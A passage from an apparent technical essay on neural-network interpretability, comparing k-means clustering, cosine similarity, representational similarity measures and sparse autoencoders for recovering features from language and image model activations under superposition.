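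Rumbelow acknowledges this limitation, using the example of a colour word whose activation vector contains features for the colour, the language of the sentence and the word's grammatical role, in descending order of weight. Coarse regions would group French and English words for the same colour. Finer regions would separate each colour by language, and still finer ones would separate those groups by grammatical role, multiplying the number of regions at each step. Only the colour feature, which is the heaviest, gets regions that correspond to it alone.

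A cluster's label can omit a weaker feature even when the clustering has separated it. If the clusters for "red" divide by grammatical role, the members of each still share the word "red", and a person or language model asked what they have in common will probably answer "red" and not mention the role.

### The colour-word test

Rumbelow tested this on 300 short prompts, each made up of a number, a colour in brackets and a second colour, such as "40 (blue) red". The three colours gave six ordered pairs, with 50 prompts for each. She recorded the activation vector at the final word in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The final colour should dominate there, because it is the word the model has just processed. The colour in brackets is background carried over from earlier in the prompt.

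She compared the regions with the known colours using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs of items on which the groupings agree, either because both put the two items together or because both keep them apart. Two unrelated groupings can agree on many pairs by chance, so the adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.adjusted_rand_score* gives the formula as

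adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index).

It is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for random ones.

The colour prompts form 44,850 pairs. Grouping them by final colour gives three groups of 100, and grouping them by ordered colour pair gives six groups of 50. Both groupings put the same 7,350 pairs together and keep the same 30,000 apart, so the Rand index is 37,350/44,850, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.61, so the adjusted index is (0.83 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.57. Regions can therefore score 0.57 when their only fault is that each one merges two whole colour-pair groups.

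| Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With three regions, Rumbelow obtained exactly one per final colour. The scores for five regions are those of a grouping that keeps one final colour whole and splits the other two by background colour, much like the K = 3 row in the earlier example. Seven regions match the ordered pairs almost perfectly, and a separate search over thresholds found a setting with six regions, one for each pair.

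The 29 regions match neither set of labels well, but the low scores need not mean that they mix colours. The index also falls when a grouping splits true groups, and it would be 0.46 and 0.21 if every region contained prompts from only one ordered pair of colours. Prompts with the same pair differ only in their number, so the extra regions probably reflect the numbers.

None of these settings gave a region for a blue background regardless of the final colour. The pattern is clearer in a variant where Rumbelow removed the prompts that ended in yellow, so that yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse setting then gave two regions, one for red and one for blue. The fine setting gave four, including one for each final colour with yellow in the background. Yellow split both of the dominant colours but had no region of its own at either setting.

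The distances between prompts and exemplars still reflected the background colour. With three regions, the nearest exemplar to each prompt gave its final colour, the second nearest gave its background colour, and the furthest gave the absent colour. Assigning each prompt only to its nearest region discards that information. The test used one template, one layer and one model, so it shows that the mechanism can operate in a real language model, but not how common it is.

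### A tree of clusters in Qwen

A larger example, from 2026, applies ordinary k-means to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. The researcher ran 50,000 documents from a public text collection through the model, dropping those shorter than 512 tokens and cutting the rest to that length. Layer 20 produced nearly 25 million activation vectors. The researcher centred the vectors and scaled them to length 1, then learned the clusters from a random sample of a million.

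The researcher first ran k-means with K = 64 to form the top level of clusters. The researcher then split every cluster in two by running k-means with K = 2 on only that cluster's vectors, and did this for five rounds in total to reach 2,048 clusters. Each of the 25 million vectors was assigned to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids, and the tree determined its cluster at each higher level.

Many of the first 64 clusters are easy to name, such as adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and biomedical terms. The noun cluster divides first into physical things and social or abstract ones, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. We would expect this if part of speech moves the vectors at these words more than the kind of noun does.

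The word "in" shows a feature splitting. All the clusters for "in" that the researcher describes descend from one first-level cluster, but by the last level there are separate clusters for "in" after a verb, at the start of a sentence, and in medical contexts. Someone looking for a feature for the word "in" would have to combine several clusters. A feature for medical text would also be split, with part of it in the medical "in" cluster and part among the biomedical terms, in a different branch. As with French in the example, a property that applies to many kinds of word is spread across many clusters. We cannot tell from the clusters whether Qwen has a single medical feature or several.

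The verb cluster divides less neatly. Its first split puts each of "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides, so it doesn't separate the verbs by word or tense. It may separate them by some property of the context that affects the vectors more than either. The split may also be arbitrary, because k-means with K = 2 returns two groups whether or not the data contain two. If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in the middle explains 75% of the variance, although there is no gap at the cut. We would need to examine the vectors on either side to tell which explanation is right.

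### Whether more clusters solve the problem

A larger K can separate weaker features that these clusters miss. In the three-feature example, eight clusters are enough to give every combination its own cluster. Finer partitions of real models' activations also keep more information. Rumbelow trained linear classifiers to predict properties of texts from the regions their tokens fell into. As the number of regions rose from 203 to 20,295, the classifiers' accuracy rose from 82% to 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers given the full activations.

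But subdividing clusters to remove mixing splits each feature across more of them. In the example, French makes up half of each cluster at K = 2, all of two clusters at K = 4, and all of four at K = 8. Separating every combination of ten independent on/off features would take 1,024 clusters, and each feature would be spread over 512 of them.

The amount of data also limits how many times clusters can be divided. The researcher who clustered Qwen had an average of about 490 training vectors for each of the 2,048 final clusters. Ten more rounds of division would leave less than one vector per cluster. Explained variance can't show when to stop, because the best achievable value never falls as K grows and reaches 100% when every vector is its own cluster. A high value also doesn't mean that the clusters separate the important features. The four clusters in the example explain 98% of the variance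 but contain no information about tense.

Shafran and colleagues give the best evidence at scale. Their method refines k-means clusters by adding ten directions of variation to each. They fitted it to Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Gemma's regions became narrower as their number grew, and many were tied to a single word, but most of Llama's still covered broad themes at 32,000. In both models, the variation remaining within regions was more related to meaning when there were more regions.

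Single concepts often covered several neighbouring regions. Happiness and surprise, for instance, had their own regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. In the versions with 8,000 regions, a language model rated 61% of 670 regions as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% as sharing a theme with all three. Using more regions did not consistently make it easier to push the studied model's output towards a chosen concept by moving its activations towards a centroid. The researchers suggest that extra regions may mainly divide broad concepts further.

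The researchers also tested whether a region's position is enough to locate information the model uses. They looked for the part of an activation vector that carries a given variable and checked whether changing that part changed the model's answer accordingly. For the continent, country or language associated with a place, the centroids of Gemma's regions alone did about as well as the full method. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when they removed the directions within regions. This fits the account of dominance if the subject of a question moves the activation vector much further than the position of the correct option does. A finer clustering might recover the correct option's position, but it would have to divide the regions for each kind of question separately according to that position.

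A better version of the reply is that researchers could compare clusters with one another. In the example with K = 8, four pairs of clusters differ only in language, and the centroids in each pair differ by (0, 1.5, 0). A researcher who noticed this repetition could identify the direction for French, even though no cluster corresponds to French. This works only if the data cover enough combinations of features. It also amounts to searching for directions that many activation vectors share, which sparse dictionary learning does from the start. Rumbelow proposes a similar method for Exemplar Partitioning, subtracting a region's nearest neighbours from it and interpreting what remains, but has not yet tested it.

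## What cosine similarity between whole activation vectors measures

Researchers often compare activation vectors by distance or angle without clustering them. They may treat high cosine similarity between two activation vectors as evidence that the inputs share features, or compare two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both. Both uses are reasonable if similarity measures shared features. Under the working model it does so only partly, because it also depends on how strong the features are and how much their directions overlap.

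### Shared features and interference

Suppose one input has feature strengths a_1 to a_n and activation vector x, and another has strengths b_1 to b_n and activation vector y. Multiplying out the two sums gives

x · y = Σ a_i b_i + Σ a_i b_j (v_i · v_j),

where the first sum runs over all features i and the second over all pairs of different features i and j. A term in the first sum is zero unless the feature is active on both inputs, so this sum measures what the inputs share. The second sum is interference, and it would vanish if all the directions were orthogonal. Cosine similarity divides the total by the lengths of x and y.

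In the simplest case, two inputs each have k active features of strength 1 and share s of them. The first sum is then s. Each vector has length about √k, so the cosine is about s/k.

The size of the interference depends on the feature directions. If they are random, the inner product of any two has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. The second sum has about k² of these terms, but the positive and negative ones largely cancel, so its typical size is k/√d. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is about k, leaves 1/√d. The cosine is therefore about s/k, give or take 1/√d.

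With d = 4,096 and k = 50, one shared feature adds 0.02 to the cosine, while interference typically moves it by 0.016 in either direction. A pair of inputs with no shared features would have a higher cosine than a pair with one shared feature about 18% of the time. With d = 512, interference typically moves the cosine by 0.044, and this would happen about 37% of the time.

Interference matters less when two inputs share a lot. Packing n strengths into d numbers along random directions is an example of what statisticians call random projection. Li (2018), in *Sign-Full Random Projections*, gives the noise in the cosine after such a projection as about (1 − c²)/√d, where c is the cosine without interference. Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, derive the same formula for compressed graph data. For k = 50 it gives:

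| Shared features (s) | Cosine without interference | Typical noise, d = 4,096 | Typical noise, d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The noise is zero in the last row because two inputs with the same features at the same strengths have the same activation vector. By contrast, Li points out that the plain inner product's noise is largest for identical inputs, because interference among an input's features also changes the length of its vector. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by the vectors' lengths.

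The feature directions in a trained network may not be random. If related features have overlapping directions, part of the second sum carries information about meaning rather than noise.

### Unequal strengths

Features usually differ in strength, and this can distort the cosine far more than interference does. Suppose every input has one feature of strength 10 and 49 features of strength 1, all in orthogonal directions, so there is no interference. The squared length of each activation vector is 100 + 49 = 149. Two inputs have a cosine of 100/149, or 0.67, if they share only the strong feature, and 49/149, or 0.33, if they share only the 49 weak ones.

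So the pair with one feature in common out of 50 has twice the cosine similarity of the pair with 49 in common. A shared feature contributes the product of its strengths on the two inputs, so a feature that is ten times as strong on both counts a hundred times as much. If the directions were instead random in 4,096 dimensions, interference would typically change either score by only about 0.01.

Cosine similarity is a poor estimate of how many features two inputs share. A high cosine does mean that their activation vectors point in similar directions, and a later layer that responds to the strongest feature would treat the inputs alike. But a network can rely just as much on a weakly represented feature as on a strong one, as the networks with one easy and one hard feature showed.

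### The offset common to all activations

The component that a language model's activation vectors share can greatly increase their cosine similarities. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in GPT-2. It averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

An average cosine similarity of 0.6 between unrelated vectors means that their common component, or offset, makes up roughly 60% of their squared length. If the offset is orthogonal to the feature directions, sharing one of 50 equally strong features adds only 0.008 to the cosine, instead of the 0.02 it would add without the offset.

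Raw scores are therefore hard to interpret. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words from each score, which corrects the overall level but leaves the order of the pairs unchanged.

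Centring the vectors (subtracting their mean) removes the offset. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare the offset's effect to viewing a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. They ran k-means on activations from two models and measured the average cosine similarity between centroids. Centring reduced it from 0.362 to 0.002 for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and from 0.298 to −0.001 for DINOv2, an image model.

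This problem is separate from superposition. A layer with fewer features than dimensions can still have an offset, and centring does not make overlapping feature directions orthogonal. The offset may not reflect anything the network represents. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites research showing that the vectors language models store for each token spread out almost evenly around their own centre. It also cites work that traced that centre's shift away from the origin to Adam, a standard training algorithm.

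An offset does more damage when researchers average the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before comparing texts. Averaging preserves the offset but cancels much of the rest, so longer texts look more alike. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, estimate the expected cosine between two unrelated texts of T_1 and T_2 tokens as

1 / √((1 + r/T_1)(1 + r/T_2)),

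where r is the total variance of the vectors around their mean divided by the squared length of the offset. They checked this on random vectors in 4,096 dimensions with an offset of length 10 and a variance of 1 per dimension, which makes r about 41. By the formula, two single vectors have an expected cosine of 0.02, averages of 100 and 30 vectors have 0.55, and two averages of 100 vectors have 0.71. None of these vectors has any content.

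Researchers had reported that language models represent programs in other languages much like programs in Python. Mitra and Kumar later found that, in four models trained on code, the ratio of the programs' lengths alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variation in this apparent similarity to Python.

Sometimes a single token makes the cosine high. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all tokens gave almost any two words a cosine of about 1.000, even words paired at random. One token near the start of the text had such large activations that it dominated every average, so the researchers left out the first token.

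Centring does not remove the problem of unequal strengths. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four language models with 768 dimensions and found that between one and five coordinates dominated the cosine in the later layers. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

The coordinates that dominated the cosine also varied a great deal. If they had been constant, they would have pushed all the scores towards 1, and the differences between pairs would have come from the other coordinates. When the researchers removed one dominant coordinate from the eleventh layer of BERT, the new cosines explained only about 5% of the variation in the old ones. They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated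 the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In their tests this brought cosine similarities closer to people's judgements of how similar words are. Brzozowski and Chung object that dividing gives special status to the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in the layers they study. Standardising helps when the excess variance lies along a few coordinates, as it did in the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested. But a strong feature whose direction is spread evenly over hundreds of coordinates would remain just as dominant, because standardising would shrink all those coordinates by similar amounts.

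The effect of centring also depends on how researchers use the similarity scores. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) relates the cosine similarities between language models' hidden states to the models' behaviour in word-association tasks. Centring improved the average fit at the best layer only from 0.665 to 0.691, where 1 would be perfect. A small gain makes sense here, because a regression can absorb a constant added to every similarity.

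### Comparing two networks

Researchers can also use similarities between inputs to compare networks whose neurons do not correspond to one another. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, they run the same inputs through both networks, compute the similarity between the activations for every pair of inputs within each network, and correlate the two lists of similarities. A closely related method, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the inner products between the activation vectors for all pairs of inputs, puts them in a table for each network, centres both tables, and computes the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector.

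In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) asked what these scores would be for two networks that represent the same n features with the same strengths on every input but along different directions. In either network, the inner product of two inputs' activation vectors is the sum of a_i b_j G_ij over all pairs of features i and j, where G_ij is the inner product of v_i and v_j. The values G_ij form the Gram matrix. Since the strengths are the same in both networks, the inner products can differ only because the Gram matrices do.

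The researchers assume that the strengths are white, meaning that they have zero mean and equal variance and are uncorrelated. For two independent inputs, the products a_i b_j are then also uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation between two weighted sums of these products is the cosine between the two lists of weights. With many inputs, RSA and linear CKA therefore both reduce to the cosine between the two Gram matrices, each treated as a list of n² numbers.

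We can estimate this cosine when the two packings are random and unrelated. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the inner product of a direction with itself, which is 1, so the diagonals contribute n to the inner product of the two matrices and n to the squared length of each. The off-diagonal entries are unrelated between the networks, so their products roughly cancel, but their squares add about n²/d to each squared length. The cosine is therefore about n/(n + n²/d) = d/(d + n).

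For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 100/1,100, or about 0.09, although the networks represent the same features. The score can be even lower. It is exactly 0 if both networks place five white features at the corners of a pentagon, one in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

In a single network with 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the measured similarities between inputs have a correlation of only about 0.30 with the similarities computed from the feature strengths alone. If two such networks have unrelated interference, the correlation between their measured similarities is therefore about 0.30 × 0.30, which is the 0.09 above.

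Liu and colleagues tested the prediction with simulated inputs. They gave each input 1,000 random feature strengths between 0 and 1, kept only the largest few (from 2 to 64), and set the rest to zero. They then packed the features into two networks along random directions, using 200 pairs of packings for each setting. The scores closely followed the formulas. But because they kept only the largest of 1,000 values, the active strengths were all close to 1, so the simulation did not test the formulas on unequal strengths.

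### When sharing fewer features gives a higher score

Similarity scores can be low for identical features, and they can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues found this by simulating pairs of networks with 1,000 features each, of which 70% to 100% were shared, and varying the number of dimensions in one network of each pair. Some pairs with only partly overlapping features scored higher than pairs with identical features because the networks had more dimensions.

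If two networks each pack 1,000 features into 450 dimensions and have 700 features in common, extending the estimate above to partial overlap gives an expected score of about 0.22. If they have all 1,000 features in common but one network has only 150 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.20.

This could also explain why larger networks tend to look more alike, which some researchers take as a sign that networks converge on the same representation as they grow. Under the random model, two networks with the same 1,000 features would score 0.09 with 100 dimensions each and 0.29 with 400, without any change in what they represent. Liu and colleagues raise this explanation but don't show that it accounts for the trend in real networks.

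### Recovering the agreement from sparse autoencoders

If superposition hides the agreement between two networks, undoing the superposition should reveal it. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a linear regression on one network's representation predicts the other network's activations. They used regression rather than RSA or CKA for this test, but in their simulations raw activations scored lower on all three measures as compression increased.

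They began with a case where they knew the features. They trained pairs of small networks to compress and then recover 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. Regression from one network's raw activations to the other's got worse as the number of dimensions fell, but regression from the recovered features stayed nearly perfect until there were too few dimensions to recover them.

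The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations alone. Regression from the latents did much better than regression from raw activations and, when there were enough dimensions, came close to the results with the recovered features. However, the researchers made the task easier by setting the number of latents and the number active at once to the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

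For real networks, they used 630 pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP, with 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For most pairs, latents from one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than raw activations did. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the target activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, which are sparse sums of directions by construction.

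This is weaker evidence for superposition than the simulations are. The researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair of layers jointly, and trained each layer's latents to reconstruct the activations of both layers. The latents were therefore trained on the same task that the comparison measured. They are also a nonlinear function of the activations, so they could outperform a linear regression even if neither layer were in superposition.

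### What the prediction assumes

The value d/(d + n) depends on white features and unrelated packings, and real networks probably violate both assumptions. Features such as "French text" and "Paris" occur together, so their strengths are correlated. Networks with similar designs and training data may also arrange their features in similar ways, which would raise the score. Liu and colleagues note that some visual features, such as those that face-selective brain cells respond to, are strikingly consistent across individuals and species.

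Unequal strengths also violate the assumption of white features, and they can make two networks look either more or less alike. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on easy features, hard features or both, and found that the easy features dominated the similarity scores. Networks trained on an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs.

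Repeated features have much the same effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two networks can have the same set of response patterns and still get very different RSA results if they repeat those patterns a different number of times. For example, nine neurons that carry the same feature act like one neuron with three times the strength, so the feature contributes nine times as much to an inner product. These effects don't require superposition, so we can't use a low score between real networks to determine how many features they pack into a layer.

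### Matching neurons one by one

Other methods compare networks neuron by neuron. They pair each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairs whose activations correlate most strongly overall, and average those correlations. A variant called soft matching lets a neuron split its match among several partners, so the two networks can differ in size.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that these scores also fall when networks mix the same features differently. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and the best-matching neuron in the other responds equally to that feature and two others, all uncorrelated, the two neurons correlate at 1/√3, or about 0.58. If neurons in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while neurons in the other combine 2 and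 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best pairs correlate at only 0.5.

But matching scores can fall without any superposition, just because the axes are different. Rotating two features by 45 degrees in a layer with two neurons, as in the earlier example of polysemanticity, lowers the matching score from 1 to 0.71. RSA and linear CKA stay at 1 because rotation does not change the inner products between the inputs' activation vectors.

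Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with each feature active on 10% of inputs. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they mixed their shared features differently, and few neurons in one had a close counterpart in the other. The researchers then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network and matched latents instead of neurons. This raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common.

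They ran the same test on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, training each twice from different starting weights. Matching latents instead of neurons raised the score in both of the transformer layers they examined and in a late layer of ResNet50, but lowered it in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. They suggest that features in that layer may already be fairly well separated, so the autoencoder's errors lower the score more than further separation raises it. They trained each autoencoder on only one network, so the gains can't come from training the latents to predict the other network, as they could in the DINO and CLIP test.

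In regression, one network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But when the researchers used latents for both networks, the prediction was worse than with neurons for both, except in the toy networks with 32 neurons. They attribute the worse prediction to the reconstruction errors of the two autoencoders adding up.

Latents also improved predictions of activity in the visual cortex of people looking at photographs. For the person whose results the researchers report in detail, the gain was 13.9% with ResNet50 and 3.5% with the transformer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can check how real networks arrange their features, and that the autoencoders may be constructing useful new representations rather than undoing superposition.

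### Why the features can still be recoverable

These low scores may seem to conflict with compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It relies on packings that approximately preserve distances between sparse vectors, which would seem to preserve similarities between inputs too.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) says a packing has the restricted isometry property for sparsity s if, for every list of strengths with at most s nonzero entries, the squared length of the resulting activation vector is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of the list. Two inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k strengths, so the property for sparsity 2k limits how much the distance between their activation vectors can differ from the distance between their lists of strengths. If δ is below 1/3 at that sparsity, an algorithm can recover all the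 strengths of such an input exactly by finding the list with the smallest total absolute strength that produces its activation vector.

An error that is small relative to a distance can still be larger than the differences between distances. When each input has 50 active features of strength 1, the squared distance between two inputs before packing is 100 if they share no features, 98 if they share one, and 0 if they share all 50. With δ = 0.3, packing could turn a squared distance of 100 into anything between 70 and 130. The packing would still meet the condition for exact recovery, but you could not reliably tell from the distances which of two nearly unrelated pairs shares a feature. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case, but with random directions in 4,096 dimensions the error is usually about 2, which is as large as the effect of sharing one feature.

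Most pairs of inputs share few or no features. If each input has 50 of 16,000 features active at random, about 85% of pairs share none and 13% share exactly one. The true similarities of these pairs are almost all close to zero, so their measured similarities differ mostly because of interference. In 4,096 dimensions, shared features account for only about 20% of the variance in the cosines. RSA measures agreement across all pairs, so these pairs largely determine its result.

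A decoder uses the feature directions and the fact that few features are active to work out the feature strengths on each input separately, so it does not need similarities between inputs. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, two networks could therefore have low similarity scores even with enough dimensions for exact recovery.

Cosine similarity reflects shared features much more reliably for near neighbours than for typical pairs. Suppose we compare an input with a million others that share none of its 50 features. With random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine from interference would be around 0.08. An input that shares ten features has a cosine of about 0.20, so it would stand out clearly. In 512 dimensions, the highest cosine from interference would be around 0.21, which is enough to hide that input but not one that shares 20 features and has a cosine of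 about 0.40.

Liu and colleagues also expect superposition to distort local neighbourhoods less than overall similarity, and they cite a study of real networks that found this pattern. They leave the formal analysis to future work. Clusters consist mostly of near neighbours, so random interference should disturb a tight cluster less than a whole similarity matrix. But the members of a tight cluster need not share most of their features. If two inputs each have one feature of strength 10 and 49 of strength 1, their cosine similarity can be 0.67 even when they share only the strong feature.

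## Clustering as a dictionary that allows one entry per input

K-means and sparse dictionary learning are versions of one method. Both learn a dictionary, a set of M vectors D_1 to D_M, and describe each activation vector x by a code z, a list of M weights:

x ≈ z_1 D_1 + z_2 D_2 + … + z_M D_M.

In k-means, M equals K, the dictionary entries are the centroids, and the code is 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for the others. In sparse dictionary learning, the code can have up to k nonzero weights of any size. The researcher chooses k, hoping it matches the number of features active on an input.

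### The shared objective

If Dz stands for the weighted sum, both methods minimise the total squared error over the dataset,

Σ ‖x − Dz‖²,

and differ only in the constraint on each code:

- **k-means:** one entry of z is 1 and all the others are 0.
- **Sparse dictionary learning:** at most k entries of z are nonzero.

The connection has long been known in signal processing. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, describe clustering as an extreme case of sparse representation and derive a dictionary-learning algorithm from k-means. It alternates two steps:

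1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a sparse code for every vector.
2. Take the dictionary entries one at a time. For the vectors that use an entry, subtract what the other entries contribute, then replace the entry with the direction that best fits the remainders and update its weights.

If each code may have only one nonzero weight, and that weight must be 1, there are no contributions from other entries to subtract. The best-fitting entry is then the mean of the vectors that use it, and the algorithm is exactly k-means.

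The first step is much harder for sparse codes. K-means only has to find the nearest of K centroids, but no known algorithm always finds the best combination of k entries quickly. K-SVD therefore relies on approximations, such as choosing the entries one at a time. Because of this approximation, K-SVD, unlike k-means, is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, apply the same framework to methods for interpreting image classifiers. Principal component analysis (PCA) minimises the same error but requires the dictionary entries to be orthogonal and lets an input use any number of them. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires all entries and weights to be zero or positive. A sparse autoencoder computes the weights with a neural network and limits how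 many are nonzero. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also treats these methods as differing only in their constraints.

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, non-negative factorisation and PCA on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers. K-means had the largest relative reconstruction error, between 0.66 and 0.84 depending on the classifier, compared with 0.57 to 0.75 for non-negative factorisation and 0.54 to 0.73 for PCA. But when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, the k-means centroids changed least and the PCA directions changed most. They favour non-negative factorisation as a compromise, because a k-means code cannot represent an image that combines several concepts.

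### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for the best combination with a single calculation. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, an activation vector passes through these steps:

1. **Encoder:** compute p = W_enc(x − b). This subtracts a learned centre b from x and takes the inner product of the result with each of M encoder directions, giving one number per latent.
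2. **TopK:** keep the k largest numbers in p and set the others to zero. The result is the code z.
3. **Decoder:** compute x̂ = W_dec z + b. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, so x̂ is the centre plus a weighted sum of k of them.

The loss is ‖x − x̂‖², and training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b by gradient descent to reduce it.

The earlier example of medical text, French and the past tense shows how the codes differ from clusters. Suppose b is zero and each of the three latents has a different feature direction as both its encoder and decoder direction. For a French medical text in the past tense, x is (3, 1.5, 0.5). With k = 2, the TopK step keeps 3 and 1.5, and the decoder returns (3, 1.5, 0). The autoencoder reconstructs the other seven activation vectors exactly, so it explains about 99% of the variance. Four clusters explained 98%, but they split the French inputs between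 two clusters, whereas the French latent is active on exactly the French inputs. The tense latent is inactive on past-tense inputs that are both French and medical.

This shows what a sparse code can express, but training may not find that code. With k = 1, the same dictionary would fail to record French in any medical text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an autoencoder with too few active latents may also learn the wrong directions.

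Earlier sparse autoencoders set negative numbers to zero instead of applying TopK, and added a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the weights in z. The penalty makes codes sparse but also shrinks the remaining weights. TopK avoids the shrinkage but gives every input the same number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average number, so an input with little content can use fewer. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did.

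Many latents in large dictionaries stop activating, or "die", during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by starting the encoder directions equal to the decoder directions and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Aharon and colleagues used a similar remedy in K-SVD, replacing a little-used entry with the data vector that the dictionary represented worst.

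A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still be a poor one. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with k = 1 and unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every direction, but it would reveal no structure. K-means reaches the same limit when every vector has its own cluster.

### How many codes each method has

A k-means dictionary with 16,384 centroids has 16,384 possible codes, or 2^14. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active, can choose its active set in about

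16,384^50 / 50! ≈ 2^700 / 2^214 = 2^486

ways, even before the strengths are taken into account. K-means would need that many clusters to give each set its own.

Almost none of these sets will occur. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, which is only about 2^35. An autoencoder can represent a combination that was missing from its training data if it has learned each part from other inputs, whereas k-means can give a combination its own cluster only if the data contain examples of it.

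The count is also an upper limit, because an encoder may be unable to produce some sets. If the encoder directions are the five corners of the pentagon and k is 2, there are ten pairs of latents. But the two largest inner products always belong to neighbouring corners, so only five pairs can occur, and the encoder can never select features 1 and 3 together.

The larger number of codes makes it hard to compare the two methods fairly. Recording which of 16,384 centroids is nearest takes 14 bits. Recording which 50 latents are active takes 486 bits, and recording each one's strength, rounded to one of 256 values, takes another 400. Because its code can hold so much more information, an autoencoder should reconstruct activations better than k-means with the same number of entries, whether or not the activations are sums of a few features. A higher explained variance than k-means is therefore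 weak evidence for superposition.

### The regions of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder also divides activation space into regions. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) observes that x̂ is an affine function of x (a linear function plus a constant) as long as the same latents are active. When the active set changes, a different affine function applies. The autoencoder is therefore piecewise affine, with one region for each active set that can occur.

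A "k-means autoencoder" has an encoder that outputs the code of the nearest centroid and a decoder that outputs the centroid itself. All inputs in a centroid's region therefore get the same reconstruction, and the loss equals the k-means objective. A sparse autoencoder is more general because its reconstruction can vary within a region and it can have far more regions than dictionary entries.

The regions themselves also have similar shapes. Suppose the encoder gives latent i the number w_i · x + c_i, where w_i is its encoder direction and c_i a constant. Expanding the squared distance between x and w_i gives

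‖x − w_i‖² − (‖w_i‖² + 2c_i) = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i · x + c_i).

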